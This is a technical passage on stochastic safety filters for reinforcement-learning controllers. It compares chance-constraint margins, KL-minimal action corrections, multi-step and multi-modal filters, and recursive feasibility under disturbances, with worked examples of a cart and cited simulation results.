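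| Sub-Gaussian, with variance proxy equal to the variance | 3.03 | 4.50 |
| Known variance and a single peak | 6.59 | 105 |
| Known variance only | 9.95 | 158 |

The last row uses the Cantelli inequality, a one-sided form of Chebyshev's, which holds for every distribution with the given mean and variance. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg warn that it is very conservative when the noise is Gaussian. The row above it uses the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality, as *Chance Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Systems* does. Both are tolerable at 1%, but not at the risk level that a 1% limit per episode requires. At that level, Cantelli's multiplier of 158 would mean a margin of 32 m/s² for a cart that can accelerate at 2 m/s².

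Sub-Gaussian noise is a middle case between Gaussian noise and noise with an arbitrary distribution. A random error X with mean zero is sub-Gaussian if, for every real number λ, the average of exp(λX) is at most exp(λ²σ²/2), where the constant σ² is called the variance proxy. Informally, its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance σ². The class includes every Gaussian and every bounded distribution. For any positive λ, the definition implies that X exceeds a margin m with probability at most exp(λ²σ²/2 − λm). The bound is tightest at λ = m/σ², where it equals exp(−m²/(2σ²)), and setting this equal to δ gives m = σ√(2 ln(1/δ)). This margin fits into the same cone constraint, with the larger constant √(2 ln(1/δ)) in place of Φ⁻¹(1 − δ).

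Ao, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise*, built a controller on this bound and tested it in simulation on a mass with a spring and damper, a landing rocket, and a surgical drill. They first predicted regions that should contain the system's error at least 95% of the time. At the worst moment, the Gaussian regions contained it 89% of the time for the mass, 64% for the rocket and 94% for the drill. The rocket's figure was lowest because its noise became seven times larger near the ground. The sub-Gaussian regions contained the error about 99% of the time in all three tests, so they were somewhat larger than necessary.

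The differences were smaller once the controllers were running. On the spring system, the Gaussian controller broke its limits in 10% of 100 runs at the worst moment, compared with 5% for the sub-Gaussian controller and none for one based on Chebyshev's inequality. Their average costs were 3.10, 3.84 and 6.34, respectively. On the other two systems, even the Gaussian controller stayed within the permitted 5%. A worst-case controller found no feasible plan on any of the three systems. Ao and colleagues estimated some of the variance proxies from 5,000 samples, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

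The proxy can also come from a known bound. Teutsch and Leibold (2026), in *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances*, note that if an error always stays within ±d, then d² is a valid variance proxy. For a single error, the resulting margin is looser than the bound itself, because at 1% risk it is 3.03d although the error can never exceed d. But Ao and colleagues show that proxies add in the same way as variances, so the margin for the sum of n errors with the same bound is 3.03d√n, while the worst case is nd. The sub-Gaussian margin is therefore smaller from about ten errors onwards.

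Teutsch and Leibold's main contribution is to extend the method to systems whose model must be estimated from noisy data. They add a second margin for the estimation error, which grows with the square root of the number of unknown parameters. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) applies the sub-Gaussian assumption to nonlinear systems.

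Heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common than in a Gaussian, has no variance proxy. *Approximate Stochastic Optimal Control for Linear Time Invariant Systems with Heavy-tailed Disturbances* (2022) instead uses the quantiles of the actual distribution, which the designer has to know, and splits the risk with Boole's inequality. One of the two resulting kinds of constraint is reverse convex, meaning that the permitted region is the outside of a convex set, so an ordinary convex solver cannot handle it directly.

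A designer who has only recorded data can use a distributionally robust constraint, which must hold for every distribution in a set of plausible ones. *Stochastic MPC with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (Mark and Liu, 2020) includes all distributions within a certain distance of the recorded samples. This distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The permitted distance shrinks as data accumulates, so the constraint becomes less strict. The guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, since the samples might be unrepresentative, and it assumes that the true distribution has light tails.

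The most direct method requires a condition to hold for every recorded disturbance, or "scenario". Wabersich and Zeilinger do this in their 2018 filter to compute how far the true state can drift from the planned path. With d unknowns and N independent samples, the probability that the computed result fails for more than a fraction δ of disturbances is at most the sum of C(N, i) δⁱ(1 − δ)^(N−i) for i from 0 to d − 1. Their example has four unknowns and 600 measurements, and they report that the condition holds with probability 0.97.

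The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but the samples must come from the conditions in which the system will operate. In the rocket test of Ao and colleagues, a sampling method calibrated on different control inputs contained the error only 64% of the time. Smaller risk limits also require many more samples. With four unknowns, 99% confidence that the risk is at most 1% requires about 1,000 samples, and the same confidence for a limit of 4 × 10⁻⁵ requires about 250,000.

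## Choosing the smallest correction

Many action distributions can satisfy the chance constraints, and the safety guide picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the base policy's proposal.

### The full problem

Write N(m, C) for a Gaussian with mean m and covariance C. At each step, the guide receives the present state s₀ and the base policy's proposal N(m, C). The solver chooses the mean μ₀ and scaling matrix Σ̄₀ of the first action, and fixed values for the later actions a₁ to a_(H−1). It minimises

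KL( N(μ₀, Σ̄₀Σ̄₀ᵀ) ‖ N(m, C) )

subject to four conditions:

- The predicted mean states follow the model, starting from s₀.
- At each step before H, the state is outside S with probability at most ε.
- At step H, the state is outside S_T with probability at most ε.
- Every action after the first lies within the machine's input limits.

The two probability conditions become cone constraints, and the others are linear if the input limits are. A standard solver can therefore find the best answer reliably as long as the objective is convex too. For d inputs, twice the divergence is

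log det C − log det(Σ̄₀Σ̄₀ᵀ) − d + Tr(C⁻¹Σ̄₀Σ̄₀ᵀ) + (m − μ₀)ᵀC⁻¹(m − μ₀).

Pfrommer and colleagues equate this expression with the divergence, leaving out the factor of one half. The error doesn't change which distribution is closest. It matters only when the guide relaxes its limits, because it doubles the weight of the objective relative to the penalty on slack.

### Why the safe distribution comes first

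The KL divergence is not symmetric, and Pfrommer and colleagues put the safe distribution first to make the objective convex. With one input, let s be the proposal's standard deviation and σ the corrected one. The objective is then

−ln σ + σ²/(2s²) + (μ₀ − m)²/(2s²) + a constant,

and each term is convex. In the opposite order it would be ln σ + (s² + (μ₀ − m)²)/(2σ²) plus a constant, which stops being convex once σ² + (μ₀ − m)² exceeds 3s².

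The convexity argument also needs a condition on Σ̄₀ that Pfrommer and colleagues do not state. Different scaling matrices can describe the same distribution. For the cart, σ = 0.2 and σ = −0.2 give the same Gaussian, but halfway between them σ is zero and the divergence is infinite. The divergence is therefore not convex over that range, because a convex function can't rise between two points where its values are equal.

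The remedy is to require Σ̄₀ to be lower triangular with positive diagonal entries. The term −log det(Σ̄₀Σ̄₀ᵀ) then equals −2 times the sum of the logarithms of those entries, which is convex. *Orthogonally Decoupled Variational Gaussian Processes* (2018) uses this condition to show the divergence is strongly convex in the matrix, and *On the Convergence of Black-Box Variational Inference* (2023) imposes a similar one. The restriction excludes no useful distribution, because every positive definite covariance has exactly one factor of this form.

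### The cart's correction

The cart is again at 0.61 metres, moving at 0.9 metres per second, with H = 6. It can still stop in time if and only if its first acceleration is at most 1. With ε = 0.01 split between the two rows of the terminal set, the guide requires μ₀ + kσ ≤ 1, where k = 2.576. Suppose the base policy proposes N(1, 0.5²), so half of its draws are too high.

The best correction uses the whole allowance, so μ₀ = 1 − kσ. Substituting this into the objective leaves a function of σ alone:

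−ln σ + (1 + k²)σ²/(2s²) + a constant.

Its derivative is zero at σ = s/√(1 + k²) ≈ 0.181, which gives a mean of 0.534 and a divergence of ½ ln(1 + k²) ≈ 1.016. The guide therefore returns about N(0.534, 0.181²).

Moving only the mean would give N(−0.288, 0.5²), with a divergence of 3.32. The cart would then brake on average, even though the policy proposed accelerating. The guide keeps the cart accelerating on average by cutting the spread to 36% of its original size, so some of the safety comes from reduced exploration.

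Stricter tolerances reduce exploration further but hardly change the mean. A 1% limit on a 250-step episode requires a multiplier of 3.94 for a single row, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.123 but the mean only to 0.515. If the proposal is centred on the limit, the guide never lowers the mean by more than the proposal's standard deviation, however small ε is.

The guide removes more of the policy's exploration when the policy proposes a harder push. For a proposal of N(2, 0.5²), it returns about N(0.80, 0.08²), so the cart accelerates harder on average than after the milder proposal, but with much less variation.

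The order of the two distributions affects the spread of the corrected distribution as well as the convexity. With the proposal first, the closest permitted distribution to N(1, 0.5²) is N(−0.288, 0.5²), which keeps all of the spread. The divergence is an average over draws from the first distribution, so when the safe distribution comes first, choosing actions that the policy would rarely propose increases the divergence a lot, while leaving out some that it would propose increases it little. When the proposal comes first, narrowing increases the divergence a lot because it leaves out actions the policy would often propose. Pfrommer and colleagues put the safe distribution first for convexity, but this order favours narrow distributions, which matters to a designer who wants to preserve exploration.

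### Correcting the drawn action instead

A predictive safety filter usually corrects one action at a time. The policy draws an acceleration a, and the filter finds the permitted first action u₀ that minimises ‖a − u₀‖². For the cart, this leaves draws up to 1 unchanged and replaces larger draws with 1. The table compares the resulting distribution with other ways of correcting the policy's distribution, N(1, 0.5²).

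| Correction | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 1 | KL divergence from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 |
| Safety guide | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.5% | 1.02 |
| Moving only the mean | −0.29 | 0.50 | 0.5% | 3.32 |
| Closest Gaussian by squared distance | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 1.60 |
| Correcting each draw | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0% | Infinite |
| Redrawing until the action is safe | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0% | 0.69 |

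The single-action filter makes the smallest correction to every draw, since no safe action is closer to the one the policy drew. It leaves half of the cart's actions unchanged, while the guide changes nearly all of them, including safe ones. For example, a draw one standard deviation below the mean is 0.5 under the proposal, which is already safe, but 0.35 under the guide's distribution. If both use the same random numbers, the mean squared change is 0.125 for the filter and about 0.32 for the guide.

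The KL divergence of the filter's result from the proposal is infinite. Xu and Campbell (2021) explain in *The computational asymptotics of Gaussian variational inference and the Laplace approximation* that the divergence is defined only if the first distribution gives zero probability to every event that has zero probability under the second. Half of the time, the filter chooses exactly 1, a value that a Gaussian produces with probability zero.

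The choice of distance also matters among Gaussians. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) measures a correction by the average squared difference between the original and corrected actions when both use the same random number. Under the guide's constraint, minimizing this distance moves the mean less than the guide does but cuts the standard deviation to 0.07. The KL divergence penalizes such narrowing because it includes the term −ln σ, which grows without limit as σ shrinks toward zero.

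If the model is exact, redrawing gives a smaller divergence than the guide and no risk. It keeps the proposal's shape below the limit and rescales it so that its total probability is 1. Its divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that the first draw was safe (ln 2 here), which is the smallest possible for any distribution that always stays below the limit. *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (2022) describes an approximate version that divides the action space into boxes and moves unsafe proposals into safe boxes in proportion to those boxes' original probability.

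Pfrommer and colleagues' statement that their guide "intervenes minimally" is therefore correct only among Gaussians that satisfy the guide's own constraints. Those constraints are somewhat stricter than a 1% limit requires, because the guide splits the risk between two rows that are violated together. With the exact multiplier of 2.326, the divergence would be 0.93 instead of 1.02.

For deployment with an accurate model, correcting each draw looks better than the guide in this example. The cart accelerates more on average, varies its actions more and never exceeds the limit. Redrawing is also attractive, but it is slow when most draws are unsafe. Only 2.3% of draws from N(2, 0.5²) would pass, so the guard would check 44 on average. (With one input it can compute the largest safe acceleration once and sample below it.)

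The guide's advantage is in training. Every draw above 1 becomes the same action, so proposals of 1.1 and 3 earn the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this "action aliasing", and *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that it can remove the gradient and stall training. The guide's output still depends on how far the proposal exceeds the limit, and a penalty on corrections can use that difference.

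The nearest safe action need not be the best safe action. With one input, it is the best if the result gets steadily worse on both sides of the policy's preferred action. With two inputs, a small error in steering may do much more harm than the same error in speed, and choosing the nearest safe action doesn't account for this. For methods that learn to estimate the long-run cost of each action, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) recommends choosing the safe action with the lowest estimated cost, instead of choosing the lowest-cost action overall and then moving it to the nearest safe one.

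### Limits on the first action

The guide and the filter also apply the machine's input limits differently. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems*, every planned action must stay within them, including the first. The guide applies them only from the second action onwards. It couldn't apply a strict limit to the first because that action is Gaussian, and a Gaussian's tails extend past any limit.

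This gap can make the guide accept an unsafe proposal. Suppose the cart is at 0.75 metres, moving at 1 metre per second, where even full braking at −2 is too late to stop before the wall. If the base policy proposes a narrow Gaussian around −4, the guide plans to brake at −4 for one step and then at −2, which would stop the cart at 0.97 metres. The real cart can brake at only −2, so it stops five centimetres past the wall.

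A designer can close most of the gap by requiring μ₀ − kσ ≥ −2 and μ₀ + kσ ≤ 2, which are also cone constraints. The guide would then find no plan in this state. Clipping the proposal's draws without modeling the clipping in the guide would not help, because the guide would still plan with braking that the cart doesn't have.

### When a small correction now leads to larger ones later

Both designs minimise only the current correction. This can increase the total correction over time, because a guard that leaves one action unchanged may have to make larger corrections to the next several.

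Suppose the cart starts from the same state at 0.61 metres and the policy always proposes +1. A single-action filter leaves the first action unchanged. The cart then has to brake fully for five steps, and each step corrects the proposed action by 3 metres per second squared. The squared corrections add up to 45.

A filter that minimised the sum over all six steps would plan to brake at −1.5 from the start and stop at 0.925 metres. The sum would be 37.5, and the largest correction would be 2.5. The first correction would rise from 0 to 2.5.

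Minimising only the present correction can also cause chattering. Once the filter has pushed the system back from the limit, the policy's next action may be safe again, so the filter allows it and the cycle repeats. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, found that this happens even with an accurate model. They also point out that when the model is less accurate, the filter's bounds on model error may be wrong, because engineers may not have measured how the machine responds to such rapid changes.

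Their solution is to count the corrections at the next M steps:

Σ w(j) ‖π(xⱼ) − uⱼ‖², summed over j = 0, …, M − 1.

Here π(xⱼ) is the action the policy would propose at step j, uⱼ is the filter's planned action, and w(j) is a weight. The experiments used w(j) = 0.85ʲ, so later corrections counted for less. With M = 1, this is the usual filter.

The policy's later proposals depend on states the system has not reached yet. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore run the policy on the model for M steps and use the resulting actions as the reference. This works for a neural network, which the filter can query, but not for a human operator. The safety constraints stay the same, so the filter keeps the guarantees of the controller it is built on.

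The method was tested on a simulated cart with a hinged pole, using one conventional controller and two learned ones. Compared with the one-step filter, it reduced the inputs' rate of change by up to 73%, the overall size of the corrections by up to 25%, and the largest correction by up to 52%. Solving took 7% longer with M = 2, 22% longer with M = 5, and 60% longer with M = 10.

They also flew a small Crazyflie drone along a path that repeatedly tried to cross a position limit. The table gives averages over five flights per filter, all with a conventional controller. The overall correction is the square root of the summed squared corrections, and the last column counts only corrections of at least 10% of the applied input.

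| Filter | Input rate of change (m/s) | Overall correction (m) | Largest correction (m) | Steps corrected, out of 497 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 30.3 | 2.96 | 0.46 | 76 |
| One step, with a penalty on input changes | 15.9 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 299 |
| M = 2 | 23.2 | 2.89 | 0.45 | 81 |
| M = 5 | 13.7 | 2.51 | 0.42 | 175 |
| M = 10 | 6.2 | 2.03 | 0.30 | 194 |

With M = 10, the drone's swings near the limit shrank from 16.3 to 3.6 centimetres. The filter intervened more than twice as often as the one-step filter, but its corrections were smaller overall. A designer who wants to override the policy as rarely as possible might still prefer M = 1, but for a physical machine, smoother motion is probably worth the extra interventions.

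Penalising input changes directly also reduced chattering, but it was less selective. In a separate simulation, it altered a rapid but safe motion that the one-step and multi-step filters left unchanged.

M = 2 may be a reasonable default when computing time is limited. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) used it to evaluate all its trained policies because it reduced chattering in every case and added little computation.

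The safety guide can't add a KL divergence for each later step because its later actions are fixed values, which would make those divergences infinite. A designer could instead add the squared distances between the later planned actions and the means that the policy would propose in a simulated run. The problem would remain convex because the simulation fixes those means before the solver starts.

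A filter can also learn to estimate how much correction will be needed later. In *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict the smallest total of squared corrections still needed from each state. Their filter corrects some actions that are safe now but would require large corrections later. The safety constraint remains strict and does not use the network, so a poor prediction can make the corrections inefficient but can't cause the filter to accept an unsafe action.

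The learned filter was tested in simulation on a drone that had to pass two spherical obstacles. The baseline filter made the smallest correction at each step without planning ahead. Over 100 new starting states, the learned filter reduced the average total correction by 49.5%, from 200.5 to 101.3. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead reduced it to 83.8, but took 25 milliseconds per step, compared with 3.3 for the learned filter.

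The obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, and the network's predictions applied to one fixed controller. If the base policy were still learning, future corrections would change and the network would need regular retraining. The learned filter is therefore better suited to a policy that has finished training.

*Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the stronger criticism that short-horizon filters can let the system enter states from which no action can keep it safe. This criticism applies to filters that omit the terminal set or rely on an inaccurate model.

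### Policies with several distinct options

A single Gaussian describes one preferred action and variations around it. Some policies have several good options, such as passing a pillar on the left or on the right. A Gaussian fitted to both would have its mean between them, which would steer toward the pillar.

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, replace the Gaussian with a weighted sum of several. Each one, called a mode, describes a whole planned path. If x is a path and mode m has weight αₘ, mean path μₘ and covariance Σₘ, the policy's distribution is

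P(x) = Σ αₘ N(x; μₘ, Σₘ), summed over the modes.

The filter has to return one path, so Jun and Joa treat that path as a Gaussian with a tiny spread and minimise its KL divergence from P, with the arguments in the same order as in the safety guide. As the spread shrinks to zero, the part of the divergence that depends on the path approaches −log P(x). The filter therefore searches for the feasible path with the highest probability density under the policy.

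Each Gaussian density is an exponential, so the objective is the negative logarithm of a sum of exponentials, known as a log-sum-exp. Near one mode, it behaves like the squared distance to that mode's path. When the constraints push the path far enough away, the minimum moves to another mode. Suppose the policy gives 70% weight to passing on the right and 30% to passing on the left, and both modes have the same covariance and lie far apart. If a wall forces the right-hand path more than about 1.3 standard deviations from its mean, an unobstructed left-hand path has the higher density.

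Jun and Joa prove that the best path under the full mixture has at least as high a density as the best path for any single mode. The result follows almost directly from the objective, and it concerns the policy's preferences rather than success at the task. The proof also assumes that the solver finds the globally best path, but the problem is not convex and their solver guarantees only a local solution.

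The filter was tested on simulated parking with four possible goals. Separate policies trained for each goal were combined, with more weight given to goals that were near and ahead of the car. The 100 scenarios used 50 starting states in each of two layouts. In only one layout, a wall blocked the side that the combined policy initially favoured. A run succeeded if the car came within 1.5 metres of any goal within 50 seconds without a collision.

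One comparison filter followed only the mode with the highest weight. The other filtered each mode separately and chose the result with the highest predicted return over the horizon.

| Filter | Wall, 10 steps | Open, 10 steps | Wall, 20 steps | Open, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-weight mode only | 0/50 | 0/50 | 0/50 | 50/50 |
| Each mode separately | 0/50 | 0/50 | 0/50 | 17/50 |
| Full mixture | 48/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 49/50 |

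The mixture filter succeeded in 98 of 100 scenarios with a 10-step horizon and 99 with a 20-step horizon. No filter caused a collision, and the unsuccessful cars typically stopped. With 20 steps and four modes, the mixture filter averaged about 80 milliseconds per step in both layouts. Filtering the modes separately took 237 milliseconds with the wall and 351 without it, even though the four problems ran in parallel. Only the mixture filter's average time fits within the controller's 100-millisecond step, and it was measured on a fast desktop computer.

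The results are strong evidence that the mixture filter can switch to another option when the first is blocked, but they depend on all four goals being equally acceptable. A passenger who wanted a particular space would count a switch as a failure. In the open layout with 20 steps, the simpler single-mode filter also did slightly better, with 50 successes and a higher average return (382 compared with 360).

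The filter has no terminal set, and Jun and Joa acknowledge that a feasible plan at one step does not guarantee one at the next. Their parking test is only a mild check of this weakness because the simulated car can go from any speed to zero in a single step, so it can almost always stop where it is. A car with real brakes would need a terminal set or some other fallback.

### How much reward the correction can cost

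Jun and Joa also give a lower bound on the return of the filtered policy:

J(filtered) ≥ J(original) − √2 γA√δ / (1 − γ)².

J is the expected discounted return, and γ is the discount factor. A is the largest advantage, meaning the most an action's value can differ from the policy's average value in the same state. δ is the largest KL divergence between the filtered and original policies in any feasible state.

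The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.95, the value Pfrommer and colleagues used for their quadrotor, the factor √2 γ/(1 − γ)² is about 537. Suppose A is 1 and each reward lies between 0 and 1. No policy can then lose more than 20, so the bound is informative only if δ is below about 0.0014, which corresponds to moving the mean of a Gaussian by about a twentieth of a standard deviation. The cart's correction has a divergence of 1.016, so the bound on its loss is more than 500.

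The bound also does not cover the filter that Jun and Joa tested, because it assumes that δ is finite. Their filter returns a single action, and the divergence of a single action from a Gaussian is infinite. This problem does not show up in their derivation because the infinite part is the same for every path and so does not affect which path is best, but it does affect the bound. The theorem could apply to the safety guide, whose output keeps some spread, if the divergence stayed below a fixed value in every state.

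Jun and Joa compare returns to illustrate the bound, but they measured the original policy in an empty car park. Its average return there was 528, while the mixture filter averaged between 326 and 366 among obstacles. The difference includes the return that any safe policy would lose by driving around the obstacles.

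## Keeping the problem solvable under disturbances

The guard solves a new problem at every step, so one safe plan is of little use if the next problem has no solution. A guard has recursive feasibility if a solution now guarantees a solution at every later step. The terminal set provides this guarantee as long as the machine behaves exactly as the model predicts, but random actions and outside disturbances can remove it.

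### Shifting the old plan

The standard proof builds the next plan from the current one. Suppose the guard has found actions a₀, …, a_(H−1) that keep the predicted states in S and end at a state s_H inside S_T. The machine carries out a₀ and arrives at s₁, as predicted. The guard can reuse a₁, …, a_(H−1) and append an action that keeps the system in S_T. Such an action exists because S_T is invariant. The new plan again has H actions, and all its states meet the limits, so the next problem has a solution. The same argument applies at each later step.

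For example, suppose the cart is at 0.61 metres and moving at 0.9 metres per second. In one six-step plan, it accelerates at +1 for one step, then brakes fully for five steps and stops exactly at the wall. After the first step, the shifted plan brakes for five steps and then applies zero acceleration.

The shifted plan only guarantees that the search has a solution. The guard doesn't have to follow it and will often find a plan closer to what the policy proposes. *Probabilistic model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (Wabersich, Hewing and colleagues, 2019) gives this feasibility argument for a filter with a perfect model, then extends it to uncertain systems.

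### How one draw breaks the proof

The proof assumes that the machine arrives at s₁. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) points out that a disturbance moves it to a different state, so the old plan no longer starts from the machine's actual state.

The safety guide creates a disturbance of its own when the controller draws the first action. If the base policy proposes N(1, 0.5²) in the state above, the guide returns about N(0.534, 0.181²). Draws of 1.05 or more then have a probability of about 0.2%. After a draw of 1.05, the cart is at 0.70 metres and moving at 1.005 metres per second. Even with full braking from then on, it stops about 3 millimetres past the wall, so the next problem has no solution. (This assumes that the designer has applied the brake limit to the first action as well, which the published guide does not do.)

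Draws just below 1 barely keep the problem solvable. After a draw of 0.99, the next acceleration has to lie between −2 and −1.988. The guide has to fit a whole Gaussian into that range, which leaves almost no room for exploration.

A filter that corrects the drawn action avoids all this, because it changes 1.05 to 1 before the cart carries it out. Disturbances outside the software's control, such as wind, can still make the filter's problem infeasible. If those disturbances have a known maximum size, the designer can leave room for the worst case, but Gaussian noise has no maximum. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) describes recursive feasibility as generally unattainable under such noise and restricts its disturbances to a bounded set.

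### Testing the bound on unsafe states

Pfrommer and colleagues' Proposition 1 bounds the expected number of unsafe states in T training steps by εT. In their brief justification, they assume that each draw leads to an unsafe state with probability ε, and that otherwise the next problem has a solution.

The first assumption is too strong for the quadrotor, because different draws can violate the limits at different steps, but the risk is well below the 15% bound from Boole's inequality. With a multiplier of 2.71 for the three rows, every limit holds at every step whenever the two standard Gaussian numbers behind the action form a vector shorter than 2.71. The probability of a longer vector is exp(−2.71²/2), or about 2.5%. The terminal set has more rows and thus a larger multiplier, so it does not change this result. The argument therefore supports a bound of about 25,000 unsafe states in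 a million steps, instead of 10,000.

The second difficulty is that a bad draw can leave the problem with no solution. The guide then relaxes its limits, and ε no longer bounds the risk of the next draw. The bound on the total number of unsafe states still holds during training because Pfrommer and colleagues end an episode at the first unsafe state. Each bad draw can therefore add at most one to the total, provided every episode starts from a state with a valid plan.

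A machine in normal use has no such reset. The cart that drew 1.05 spends two steps past the wall before it rolls back, even if it brakes as hard as it can, so one bad draw produces two unsafe states, and weaker braking would produce more. The proposition is best read as applying to training episodes, with ε replaced by the true chance of spoiling a plan.

### Slack and smaller sets

Pfrommer and colleagues use two practical remedies. The first is slack, which relaxes the limits when no plan meets them and adds to the objective a penalty proportional to how far the plan exceeds each limit.

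If the penalty is proportional to the violation and its weight is high enough, the solver exceeds a limit only when it has no alternative. Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) choose the weight of their soft constraints this way in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback*. With a squared penalty, very small violations would add almost nothing to the objective.

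Once the limits are relaxed, the penalty weight also determines how strongly the guide favours safety over staying close to the policy's proposal. Suppose the cart has just drawn 1.05, the policy proposes N(1, 0.5²) again, and the guide applies a penalty of 100 for each metre by which the plan ends past the wall. The optimal distribution then has a mean of −0.25. If the cart applies that mean and then brakes fully, it stops about 9 centimetres past the wall, when 3 millimetres was possible. The penalty has to reach about 240 per metre before the optimal mean is −2. A designer can avoid choosing a weight by solving two problems in turn, the first for the smallest possible violation and the second for the smallest correction that achieves it.

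*Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) lists other ways to restore feasibility from the literature, such as minimising the probability of a violation or adjusting the permitted probability of violation until a plan exists.

The second remedy shrinks S and S_T by a factor of 1 − δ, which creates the buffer that Pfrommer and colleagues credit for the quadrotor's clean record. With δ = 0.01, the guard treats the cart's wall as being at 0.99 metres. The highest acceptable first acceleration falls from 1 to 0.8, and the guide returns about N(0.41, 0.15²). The chance of drawing more than 1, after which the cart can't stop before the real wall, falls from 0.5% to about 0.005%. A draw between 0.8 and 1 exceeds the guard's limit, but the cart can still stop in time if the relaxed guide brakes hard enough.

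Multiplying by 1 − δ moves every boundary towards the origin, which is not always inwards. For example, it would lower the quadrotor's minimum height of 0.05, allowing it to fly closer to the ground. The experiment seems to have avoided this, since Pfrommer and colleagues describe shrinking only the tilt limits. A designer can also avoid it by measuring height from a hovering position well above the ground, which puts the origin inside the set. A common factor is useful because it keeps the smaller terminal set invariant. If an action keeps a state in S_T, scaling both by 1 − δ scales the next state by the same amount.

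### Planning for a nominal system

Slack and smaller sets limit the damage when a problem has no solution. The certification scheme of Wabersich and colleagues, a filter that corrects one proposed action at a time, keeps the problem solvable even with unbounded noise.

The real system follows sₜ₊₁ = A sₜ + B aₜ + wₜ, where w contains both random noise and errors in the model. The scheme also simulates a nominal system that has no disturbances. Its state n starts at the real state and follows nₜ₊₁ = A nₜ + B cₜ, where c is the planned action. The real machine receives

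aₜ = cₜ + K(sₜ − nₜ).

K is a fixed matrix that steers the machine back towards the nominal path. Subtracting the two systems gives the error eₜ = sₜ − nₜ, which follows

eₜ₊₁ = (A + BK)eₜ + wₜ.

The planned actions cancel out, so the designer can work out the error's distribution before the machine runs, whatever the policy proposes later.

A probabilistic reachable set, R, contains the error at each step with at least a chosen probability p, given that the error starts at zero. Placing R around every point of the nominal path produces a tube that contains the real state at each step with at least that probability.

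At each step, the solver makes c₀ + K(s − n₀) as close as possible to the proposed action, subject to five conditions:

- The nominal states follow the model from n₀.
- Each nominal state stays in S with enough room to add any error in R.
- The planned actions leave similar room for the corrections made by K.
- The last nominal state lies in a terminal set that is invariant for the nominal system under these tighter limits.
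- The starting point n₀ is the state that the previous plan predicted for this step.

The last condition is the unusual one. Most controllers of this kind reset the nominal state to the latest measurement.

Suppose random gusts change the cart's speed at every step, with a standard deviation of 0.02 metres per second. Suppose also that K brakes by 4 metres per second squared for each metre the cart is ahead of the nominal cart, and by another 4 for each metre per second it is faster. The standard deviation of the position error then settles at 1.2 centimetres. For a 1% risk at each step, the nominal cart has to stay at least 2.8 centimetres from the wall, at or below 0.972 metres. K's corrections have a standard deviation of 0.11 metres per second squared, so if braking may also exceed its limit with 1% probability, the plan can brake at no more than about 1.74 metres per second squared.

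### Why noise can't make the problem unsolvable

Suppose a gust makes the cart 0.05 metres per second faster than planned. A guard that plans from the measured state has to start with this faster cart and may have no workable plan. In the certification scheme, the gust does not affect the nominal cart, which still follows the old plan, so the shifted plan is valid however strong the gust was. K makes the real cart brake by an extra 0.2 metres per second squared. Without further gusts, the real cart gets at most one centimetre ahead of the nominal one.

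The real state is the sum of the nominal state and the error. The nominal state always satisfies the tighter limits, so the real state lies in S whenever the error lies in R, which happens with probability at least p.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because its probability is calculated at time zero. Suppose gusts have left the real cart 3 centimetres ahead of the nominal one and moving 3 centimetres per second faster. A gust changes the speed first and the position only a step later, so at the next step the real cart will be 3.3 centimetres ahead whatever the wind does. If the nominal cart will be at 0.972 metres at that step, the real cart is certain to pass the wall. The 1% is still correct as an average over all the gusts that could have occurred since the start, but an operator watching this cart would want it to brake.

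Measurements enter the problem only through the objective, so the constraints don't make the cart brake. If the cart is 0.05 metres per second too fast and the policy proposes +0.5, the target for the planned action is +0.7, because K will subtract 0.2. The scheme approves the proposal if the nominal cart can safely accelerate at 0.7.

Hewing and colleagues apply the same idea to predictive controllers in general and call it indirect feedback. They tested it on a simulated mass with random disturbances. The mass's speed could exceed a limit with a probability of at most 20% at each step. Each controller ran 1,000 times, with 100 steps per run. In a second test, the actuator had only a fifth of the strength the model assumed. The table gives the average cost and the highest violation rate at any step.

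| Controller | Cost, correct model | Violations | Cost, weak actuator | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective ignores measurements | 10.41 | 10.3% | 130.10 | 21.7% |
| Indirect feedback | 7.76 | 8.0% | 91.22 | 19.8% |
| Restart from the measurement when feasible | 7.71 | 6.9% | 145.68 | 11.0% |
| Indirect feedback with soft constraints | not tested | not tested | 116.87 | 11.3% |

With a correct model, indirect feedback raises the control cost very little compared with restarting. With the weak actuator, it had the lowest control cost but came close to the permitted violation rate, and its guarantee no longer applied. The soft version adds a penalty when the state predicted from the measurement leaves the tighter limits. This cut the violation rate to 11.3% and raised the control cost by 28%. It also keeps the guarantee when the model is correct, so a guard on real hardware should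 probably include this penalty.

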